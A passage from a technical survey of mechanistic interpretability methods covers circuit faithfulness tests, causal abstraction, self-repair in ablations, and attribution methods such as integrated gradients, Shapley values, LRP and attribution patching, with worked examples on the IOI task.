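The evidence for these roles is uneven. The name movers passed a test designed for their supposed function, but Wang and colleagues say they ran out of time for some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads. They did correctly predict that repeating both names would confuse the model, as it should if the model relies on detecting a repeated name. When they added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect.

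Path patching can also test a whole hypothesis at once, as Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) showed in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. A researcher lists every path that supposedly matters and gives all the others a different input. If the list is complete, the output should stay the same.

They tried this on induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. For example, they make "athan" a likely continuation of "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". In the standard account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find what followed "N" last time. In a small two-layer model, the paths in this account explained only 28% of the induction heads' effect. Allowing more paths through the first layer raised this to 49%. The standard account seems partly true, but the heads clearly use other information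 as well.

### Tests of a circuit

Researchers with a candidate circuit can patch many components at once to test it:

- **Sufficiency:** if they replace everything outside the circuit, the behaviour should survive.
- **Necessity:** if they replace everything inside the circuit, the behaviour should disappear.
- **Minimality:** every component in the circuit should make a difference.
- **Faithfulness:** with everything outside replaced, the circuit should match the whole model's behaviour closely. This is a graded version of sufficiency.

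A common formula for faithfulness, which Mueller and colleagues adopt, is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference, $C$ is the circuit and $N$ is the whole network. The empty circuit, $\varnothing$, is the network with every component replaced. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and a score of 1 means it matches the whole network.

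Suppose the full model scores 3.56 on IOI, and replacing everything with values from the contrast input gives −3.56. If a circuit scores 2.85, then

$$f = \frac{2.85 - (-3.56)}{3.56 - (-3.56)} = \frac{6.41}{7.12} \approx 0.90$$

The choice of replacement affects this number. If the researcher used averages instead, and the empty circuit scored 0, the same logit difference of 2.85 would give a faithfulness of only 0.80.

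Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) note in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, a study of how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's numerical answers towards it. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's. Their 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, reaching 87% of full performance. A smaller circuit without the backup or negative name movers had a gap of only 0.1, so it scored better on this measure even though it described the model less completely.

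Part of the problem is that people use "faithfulness" for two aims. Mueller and colleagues distinguish finding components that improve performance from finding all components with a strong effect, helpful or harmful, and they measure the two separately. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small works needs to find the harmful components too.

Wang and colleagues added a completeness test to catch missing components. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether performance fell equally in both. The smaller circuit failed when they removed the name movers, because the full model still had its backups. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the gap between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference,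 so the model evidently uses something that the circuit leaves out.

Redundancy also complicates minimality, since removing one of eight backup heads may change very little. For each head, the researchers therefore removed some other set of heads first and then checked whether removing that head made a difference. It did for every head in the circuit, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

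### Causal abstraction

A circuit that passes all these tests may still show only where a computation happens. Causal abstraction also tests what each part does. A researcher proposes an algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we hypothesize that the network first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the result at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. Given 1, 2 and 3, this algorithm outputs 6. Given 4, 5 and 6, its intermediate sum is 9. Replacing the intermediate sum in the first calculation with 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12.

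The researcher then does the same to the network, copying the activations at $L$ from its run on 4, 5 and 6 into its run on 1, 2 and 3. The network should output 12 if $L$ holds $x + y$, 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if $L$ holds only $x$, and 15 if $L$ holds the total of all three numbers. Any of these outputs would show that $L$ matters, but only 12 would fit the proposal that $L$ holds $x + y$.

In general, for every pair of inputs $a$ and $a'$, the hypothesis requires

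$$A_{S \leftarrow a'}(a) = N_{L \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

The left side is the algorithm's output for $a$ when its variable $S$ has the value from $a'$. The right side is the network's output when location $L$ has its activations from $a'$. An attribution score is a single number for each location, so it cannot express this distinction.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model based on BERT, an earlier transformer, reached 88% accuracy on a difficult test and partly matched an algorithm from formal logic. A model of an older design reached 46% and showed no match with the algorithm.

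Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) measures how closely they match using interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of paired interventions that give the same output.

Wang and colleagues ran a less formal version of this test on the IOI circuit. They suspected that the duplicate-token and induction heads encode where a name first occurred, not which name it was. When they replaced these heads' outputs with ones from sentences that changed the position signal, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. This contrast is better evidence for the heads' role than a large effect alone would be.

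Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that the theory covers activation patching, path patching, circuit analysis and several other methods. The theory also allows a variable to be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) handles this by rotating the activations of a group of neurons into new coordinates, replacing the values of some coordinates, and rotating back.

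*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that this flexibility allows mappings between network and algorithm that are too entangled to give people much insight into the network. A match is most informative when the mapping is simple.

### Components that compensate for one another

The basic criterion can miss redundant components. If two stones hit a window at once, removing either one alone would not have saved the window, yet it would be odd to say that neither was relevant. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem when they knocked out all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, which led them to discover the backup name movers.

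They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so might encourage redundancy. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself contributes to the logit of the model's top prediction. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information they might have used.

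Another, later attention layer contributed more to the prediction than before, and some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A small effect from ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

Heimersheim and Nanda reply that compensation is usually partial, so an important component will still stand out because about 30% of its effect remains. This is reasonable for a first search, but it gives no way to correct the scores. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in several model families and sizes. Its strength varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes it more than made up for the loss.

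One remedy is to remove components in combination. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for the backup name movers by first removing the name movers and then looking for heads that have become important. The measure of success was the chance that a known backup head scores higher than some other head, where guessing would give 0.5. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.603, and the new method scored 0.941. The method can only extend a circuit whose main heads are already known.

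Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation, in which nothing switches on to repair the damage. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever A adds. Together they contribute 1. Removing A also removes the subtraction, so the logit difference falls by 1 instead of 2. The neuron appears to have repaired half the damage, although it has followed the same rule throughout.

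Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights. They varied the signal in an important neuron gradually, on a scale $\lambda$ that runs from 1 (its value on the original input) to −1 (its value on the contrast input). For many later components, the contribution to the answer followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the neuron, and $\gamma$ is negative for a counterweight. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 components had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines also predicted the effects of intermediate values not used to fit them.

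This would help explain why self-repair looks so noisy. Replacing an activation with zero or an average changes the signal by a different amount on each prompt, so the apparent repair varies too. The explanation also fits the late MLP blocks that McGrath and colleagues observed. The evidence is less complete for IOI, where seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule. The main experiments covered only one task, and the researchers had selected components with a readable link to words such as "true" and "false".

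### Unfamiliar activations and the choice of contrast

Another objection is that patching puts a network into states it would never reach by itself. If the model then fails, the cause may be the strange activation rather than the missing information. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this about one of their results. Setting the heads they had identified to zero reduced some models to guessing on logic problems, but it also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random heads. This damaged the models' reasoning much less, so unfamiliar activations alone are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

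Contrast inputs reduce the problem because each replacement is a value that the component has for some input. They do not remove it, because after a patch one head carries information about "Mary gave" while its neighbours carry information about "John gave", and no sentence produces that combination.

The result also depends on the contrast input, as the different IOI contrasts show. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring what individual components do, and a wide range for confirming that a circuit is complete.

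Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the set of inputs as part of the definition of the behaviour. The results are therefore not arbitrary, provided that researchers state which inputs they used. But under this definition, an intervention cannot show that a component is relevant in general.

### The cost of testing every component

Each component needs its own patched run. Testing every head and MLP neuron of GPT-2 small on one pair of sentences takes about 37,000 runs, and testing them on a thousand pairs takes about 37 million. Testing the connections between heads adds more runs, since there are 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

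Testing combinations is even harder. A full test of completeness for a circuit of 26 heads would cover $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues only sampled them. Larger models require more runs, and each run takes more compute. Attribution patching avoids most of this computation by estimating the effect of every replacement from gradients. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that this takes only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass.

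## Relevance as a share of the output

The effects of separate interventions don't necessarily add up to a meaningful total, because other components may compensate for the one removed. Some researchers instead define a component's relevance as its share of the network's output, which they divide among the components using explicit rules.

Researchers designed most of these rules for pixels and words, but the rules also work for hidden units with little change. The same rules are the basis of attribution patching, a fast substitute for testing every component separately.

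### Gradient times activation

A weighted sum is easy to divide among its components because each one's share is its activation $a_i$ times its weight, as in the scores for the inputs to InceptionV1's neuron 379.

No single weight connects an early component to the output $M$ of a whole network, so the gradient takes the weight's place:

$$\text{score}_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

The gradient is the rate at which $M$ changes as $a_i$ increases slightly, including the effects through all later layers. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradient for every component.

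For a non-linear network, these scores can be badly wrong in either direction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(u, 0)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 as $x$ goes from 1 to 2. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the score is zero too, even though only $x$ could have raised the output, a problem called saturation.

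The score can also be too large, as Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, point out. Suppose the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(y-1)$, so that $y$ counts only above 1. At $y = 1.1$ the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1. The score is therefore 1.1, eleven times the output it is supposed to divide. (Their own example puts $y$ just below 1, where the gradient is actually zero, but the point holds just above it.)

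### Integrated gradients

Both errors come from measuring the slope at only one point. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, measures it all the way from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

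This is not a coincidence. By the chain rule, a small step along the path changes the output at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Adding up these changes from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change on the left and the sum of the scores on the right:

$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i$$

This property is called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by summing over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the right total, and they recommend checking the total each time.

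The baseline serves as a contrast input, since the scores explain the difference between the network's outputs on the actual input and on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for pictures and all-zero embeddings for text. If the baseline were the IOI contrast sentence instead, the scores would add up to the whole change in the logit difference between the two sentences. Like patching, the path may produce unfamiliar activations, because the point halfway between the embeddings of "John" and "Mary" does not correspond to a word.

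Sundararajan and colleagues defend the method with axioms, properties they think any reasonable division should have. For example, an input that never affects the output should score zero, and two networks that compute the same function should give the same scores. These axioms, together with completeness and a requirement about combining networks, leave only methods that add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. If inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values must also receive equal scores, the path must be a straight line.

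These proofs are less decisive than they sound, because each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of such methods, makes this point. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves say that other methods, including the Shapley value, satisfy the same axioms if averaging over several paths is allowed.

### The Shapley value

Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a network, let $v(S)$ be the output when the components in the set $S$ have their original values and all the others have their contrast values. Now switch the components from contrast to original one at a time, and credit each with the change in output when it switches. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

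$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ components, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the components in $S$ switch before component $i$. The credits in any one order add up to the total change from contrast to original, so the average credits do too.

This formula includes both directions of activation patching. When $S$ is empty, the term in brackets is the effect of denoising component $i$ alone. When $S$ contains every other component, it is the effect of noising component $i$ alone. The remaining terms cover the states in between. The Shapley value is therefore an average of intervention effects, which makes it closer to the interventionist view than other ways of assigning credit are.

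The main drawback of the Shapley value is that computing it exactly requires testing every subset of the components, so researchers have to approximate it. Zhang and colleagues list versions for input features, training examples and internal units, the last of which is called Neuron Shapley.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are both complete, but they can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because it is the smaller value all along the straight path. The Shapley value gives each input ½, because the output rises only when the second input switches from its baseline value, and each input is second in one of the two possible orders. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

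### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues extended integrated gradients to hidden units with a measure called conductance. The input still moves from the baseline to its actual value, but the researcher records how much of the resulting change in output passes through one neuron $y$:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = \sum_i (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

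At each step, the expression on the right multiplies the neuron's change by the output's sensitivity to that neuron. A neuron gets no credit if it never changes or if it doesn't affect the output. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that conductance is equivalent to integrated gradients along the path that a hidden layer's activations follow as the input changes. This path is usually not straight.

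In a simple layered network, the conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the change in output. In a transformer, much of the signal bypasses any given layer through the residual stream, so that layer's heads and MLP block do not account for the whole change. Credit from different layers also overlaps. An S-inhibition head helps by steering a name mover, so adding their shares together would count part of the effect twice.

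Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with ablation in InceptionV1 on 100 photographs. For each photograph, they removed high-scoring neurons (often called filters in such networks) one at a time and measured the drop in the network's score for its chosen label. These drops had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with gradient times activation.

The researchers object that removing filters one at a time is much like measuring a gradient, so the comparison favours the simpler method, gradient times activation. They add that removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the label. They also trained new classifiers on five high-scoring filters, which reached an average accuracy of 69% with filters selected by conductance and 57% with filters selected by gradient times activation. These results support using conductance to find useful filters, but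 there is reason to prefer gradient times activation for predicting the effect of removing a single filter.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and other researchers introduced in 2015, divides the output one layer at a time. The output starts with relevance equal to its own value. Each neuron then passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it. For a neuron $j$ that computes $z_j = \sum_i a_iw_{ij} + b_j$, the basic rule is

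$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Suppose a neuron has relevance 8, and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its total of 4. They receive 6 and 2. Since each neuron hands on everything it receives, the total stays the same at every layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = \dots = M$$

This conservation law has an exception because the constant $b_j$, called the bias, also contributes to the neuron's total and so takes a share of the relevance. If the example had a bias of 4 alongside the contributions of 3 and 1, the bias would take half of the relevance. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) treats a bias as an extra neuron that is always on, so its share still counts as conserved, but none of that share reaches the inputs.

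Proportional shares also become extreme when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, their total is 0.1, so their shares are 30 and −29 times the neuron's relevance. A common remedy, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the total in the denominator. Another, the αβ-rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes it as multiplying the positive shares by $\alpha$ and the negative ones by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$ to preserve the total.

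For a network with ReLU units, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times activation. To see why, divide both sides of the rule by $a_i$:

$$\frac{R_i}{a_i} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{R_j}{z_j}$$

An active ReLU unit has $a_j = z_j$, so the ratio $R/a$ in one layer is a weighted sum of the same ratios in the next. Backpropagation computes gradients the same way. Because of biases, the input scores may not add up to the output. In practice, LRP adds the option of using a different rule wherever the gradient is unreliable.

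### Attention and normalisation

Layer normalisation is one of several parts of a transformer where the gradient is a poor measure of relevance. It divides the entries of the residual stream by a measure of their spread. Doubling every entry leaves the result almost unchanged, so the gradient-times-activation scores nearly cancel and almost all the relevance disappears. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) solves this by treating the divisor as a constant. *HiLRP* (2026) warns that relevance can vanish silently at normalisation layers when researchers apply LRP to some newer image models.

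Attention multiplies weights by values (the information that a head moves), and both depend on the input. Gradient times activation assigns the whole product to each of its factors. If the output is $u \times v$, each factor scores $uv$, so the scores add up to twice the output.

*XAI for Transformers* avoids this by holding the attention weights constant, so all the relevance goes to the values. The total is then correct, but the explanation leaves out why the head attended where it did. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads would receive no relevance for their main function, which is to steer the name movers' attention away from "John".

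Achtibat and colleagues split the relevance equally between weights and values. The half that goes to the weights must then pass through softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Their rule is

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is a raw score, $s_i$ is the weight it becomes, and $R'_i$ is the relevance of that weight. The subtraction reflects the fact that raising one weight lowers the others. This step does not conserve relevance among the raw scores. Softmax gives equal weights even when every raw score is zero, so Achtibat and colleagues regard part of the result as a hidden bias that may absorb relevance.

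Most of these calculations do not require special software. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that researchers can instead treat certain quantities as constants during the backward pass, then multiply the ordinary gradient by the activation. For AttnLRP, this ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

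Arras and colleagues also compared the rules on sentences where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb, by checking whether the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the most relevance. On GPT-2 small, holding attention constant succeeded 74% of the time and AttnLRP 71%. On Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 69% and 88%. Evidently, rules can conserve relevance and still distribute it quite differently. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between models.

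### From scores to roles in image models

LRP computes relevance for every hidden unit on its way back to the input, so a researcher can score components by stopping early. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) scored attention heads this way. But a head or neuron's share of the output does not show what it detects, and two lines of work on image models tried to determine both.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Olah and others, combined attribution with feature visualisation. Its interfaces represent hidden units of InceptionV1 with images that excite them, and use gradient times activation to estimate how much each unit supports a label. A viewer can see that something like a floppy-ear detector supports the label "Labrador retriever", which is much more useful than knowing that unit 501 does. But the image and the score come from separate procedures. The image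 shows what excites the unit in general, and the unit may have responded to something else in the photograph being classified.

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and other researchers published in 2023, connects the two more closely. To study one unit's part in the label "dog", a researcher would:

1. pass relevance from the "dog" score back to the layer that contains the unit,
2. keep that unit's relevance and set the relevance of every other unit in the layer to zero,
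3. continue back to the pixels.

The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the photograph supported the label through that unit. The researcher can also repeat the first step for many photographs and look at the ones where the unit received the most relevance.

The photographs in which a unit is most relevant to the output may differ from those that activate it most. A curve detector might respond strongly to a clock on the wall behind a dog but contribute almost nothing to the label "dog". *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) explains that activations show what a unit detects, while CRP scores also reflect how later layers use it for each class. The paper applies CRP to a model that predicts which stretches of DNA are active in different cells of a zebrafish embryo, and adds statistical tests for choosing the units because a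 unit can look highly relevant by chance.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, express the same idea in a form borrowed from probability theory:

$$R(\text{pixel} \mid \text{unit}) = \frac{R(\text{pixel},\, \text{unit})}{R(\text{unit})}$$

The formula divides the relevance that flows through both the pixel and the unit by all the relevance that flows through the unit, which gives the pixel's share. The same calculation works for sets of units in several layers, so it can follow a route through the network. Unlike probabilities, these shares can be negative.

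Achtibat and colleagues tried a similar combination on a language model, Phi-1.5. Given "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicted "Arctic", and one neuron in layer 17 had notably high relevance. The sentences that activated this neuron most were about cold temperatures, and its output weights promoted words such as "freezing". When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model's continuation placed ice bears in a candy store. The researchers used relevance to find the neuron, but their evidence for what it does came from the sentences, the weights and the intervention.

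### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, uses gradients to predict the result of activation patching. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original input and $a'$ its activation on the contrast input. If the output changed at a constant rate as $a$ moved to $a'$, the effect of the patch would be

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

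with the gradient taken on the original input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on the original input and 0.5 on the contrast input, and the logit difference rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6.

One forward pass on each input gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. These three passes replace a separate patched run for every component. If $a'$ is zero, the formula becomes gradient times activation with the sign reversed, so gradient times activation also estimates the effect of zero ablation.

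Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores connections instead of components. Because components add to the residual stream, a change in an earlier component $u$ changes the input of a later component $v$ by the same amount. The score of the connection is

$$(a_u' - a_u)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_v}$$

where $h_v$ is the input to $v$. The same three passes cover every connection in the model.

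Two refinements keep the activation difference but replace the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes one of them, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over $m$ points on the straight line between the contrast input and the original. EAP-IG is similar to conductance but does not guarantee completeness. It multiplies the average gradient by the component's total change, whereas conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the component's change during that step. The results can differ if the component changes at different rates along the path.

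Relevance patching (RelP) uses LRP instead of averaging. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with the coefficient $\rho$ that LRP multiplies by an activation to obtain its relevance:

$$(a'-a)\cdot\rho, \qquad \text{where } R = a\,\rho$$

They hold normalisation and attention weights constant, and where an MLP block multiplies two signals, they divide relevance equally between the two. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, they found that this brought scores closer to activation patching results.

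| Method | What multiplies the activation difference | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Gradient at the component | Two forward, one backward |
| EAP | Gradient at the input of a later component | Two forward, one backward |
| EAP-IG | Average gradient over $m$ points | Grows with $m$ |
| RelP | LRP coefficient | Two forward, one backward |

In each of these methods, the first factor measures how the component responds to a change in the sentence, and the second estimates how the output would respond to a change in the component. The two factors resemble the two halves of Craver's mutual manipulability test. A neuron whose activation never varies fails that test, and these methods also give it a score of zero.

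The likeness is limited. Mutual manipulability requires two separate experiments, while a product merges their results, so a large change with a slight effect can score the same as a small change with a strong effect. A head's output is also a list of numbers, and if it changes only in directions that don't affect the answer, the product is zero even though neither factor is. Most importantly, a gradient is a slope rather than an intervention, so a saturated component can have a gradient of zero even though replacing its activation would change the answer.

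### Two units and a ceiling

A very small network is enough to make these methods disagree. Suppose two units determine the output, which cannot exceed 1:

$$M = \min(1,\; a_1 + a_2)$$

Both units are at 1 on the original input, so $M = 1$, and both are at 0 on the contrast input, so $M = 0$. Either unit alone is enough to produce the full output.

| Method | Each unit's score | Sum over both units |
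|---|---|---|
| Remove one unit from the original (noising) | 0 | 0 |
| Restore one unit in the contrast (denoising) | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | 1 |
| Basic LRP rule | 0 (the bias gets 1) | 0 |

Integrated gradients raises both units together from 0 to 1. The output rises until each unit reaches ½, then stays at 1, so each unit's average slope is ½. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the units can be switched on. The first unit switched on gets 1 and the second gets 0, so each unit's average is also ½.

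LRP needs the network's actual wiring. With $s = a_1 + a_2$, one way to build the function is

$$M = s - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$$

On the original input, $s = 2$ and the ReLU unit outputs 1, so $M = 2 - 1 = 1$. The relevance of 1 then flows back as follows:

1. The direct connection from $s$ contributed 2 and the ReLU unit contributed −1, so they receive relevance of 2 and −1.
2. The ReLU unit's own total was 2 from $s$ and −1 from its bias. Dividing −1 in these proportions gives −2 to $s$ and +1 to the bias.
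3. In all, $s$ receives 2 − 2 = 0. Each of the two units therefore gets 0, and the bias gets 1.

Relevance is conserved here, but none of it goes to the units that a person would name as the reason for the output.

The example is also relevant to a complaint by Sundararajan and colleagues that LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. A second network could compute the same function as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-s)$. The basic rule still gives each unit 0, because it is equivalent to gradient times activation. But the αβ-rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which follows only positive contributions, gives each unit ½ in the first network and 0 in the second.

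This is a serious flaw in input scores, but less clearly a flaw in scores for hidden components, because those components are part of how a network implements its function. Two models could give identical answers on IOI using quite different heads, and their component scores should then differ.

All the numbers in the table are correct, but the methods measure different things. Noising gives 0 and denoising gives 1 because either unit is enough on its own. A score of ½ is a fair share of the change for two units with identical roles. The basic LRP rule shows how signals and constants combine to produce this output, and gradient times activation shows that a slight change to either unit would have no effect. A researcher needs to decide what to measure before comparing the methods' scores.

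### For and against completeness

The best argument for completeness, the requirement that shares add up to the output, is that it leaves no part of the output unassigned. In the example, noising assigns 0 to both units and leaves the entire output unexplained, so a researcher who kept only components with high noising scores would discard both. Completeness guarantees that at least one component receives a nonzero share of any nonzero output, which matters in a network with as much redundancy as GPT-2 small.

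*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) says that it lets people interpret each score as part of the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness especially important when people use the output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label.

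An interventionist can reply that completeness constrains only the total. Giving all the credit to the first unit and none to the second would also be complete. The baseline, the path and the propagation rule determine how the credit is divided, and the researcher chooses all of them. Developers of these methods also give up completeness when it conflicts with other goals. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) scores components without a contrast input and accepts a softmax rule that breaks completeness because that rule gives more stable results.

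The more basic objection is that a share doesn't predict the result of any particular experiment. No single intervention on the two units changes the output by ½. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines the same kind of gap between relevance and the effect of leaving something out in real models.

Shares can also hide how components work together. For all three functions below, the output is 1 when both units are on and 0 when both are off, and integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give each unit a share of ½.

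| Output | How the units combine | Share of each unit | Effect of removing one | Effect of restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a_1+a_2)$ | Either is enough | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| $(a_1+a_2)/2$ | Each adds half | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| $a_1a_2$ | Both are needed | ½ | 1 | 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses. To find out which of these three mechanisms a pair of heads implements, a researcher has to remove one head, restore one head, and compare the results.

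## Choosing the units to be scored

Researchers need a list of components before they can score them, and only components on the list can appear in the explanation. After 2023, many researchers who wanted units finer than an attention head trained a second model to find them, because they thought neurons were too muddled to study directly. In late 2026, several groups argued that neurons are much better units than these researchers had thought.

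### Why a neuron may respond to unrelated things

Some neurons in language models respond to unrelated inputs, as InceptionV1's neuron for cat faces and car fronts does. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A high attribution score for this neuron would not show which of the four had mattered. The researchers concluded that analysis should not start with neurons.

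The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs three features. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A later layer measures each feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction and adding up the results. If only feature 2 is present, the three measurements are −½, 1 and −½, and a ReLU removes the negative ones. If features 1 and 2 are both present, they interfere, and each measures ½ instead of 1. The scheme works well as long as few features are present at once. A space with hundreds of dimensions can have far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions.

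The first neuron in this example takes the values 1, −½ and −½ for the three features, so it responds to all of them. If real networks work like this, researchers should score feature directions instead of neurons, but they have to find the directions first.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. It approximates each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

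$$h \approx \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i, \qquad f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i\cdot(h-b) + c_i\big)$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned feature, $f_i$ is how active it is, and training sets the directions $d_i$ and $e_i$ and the constants $b$ and $c_i$ to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

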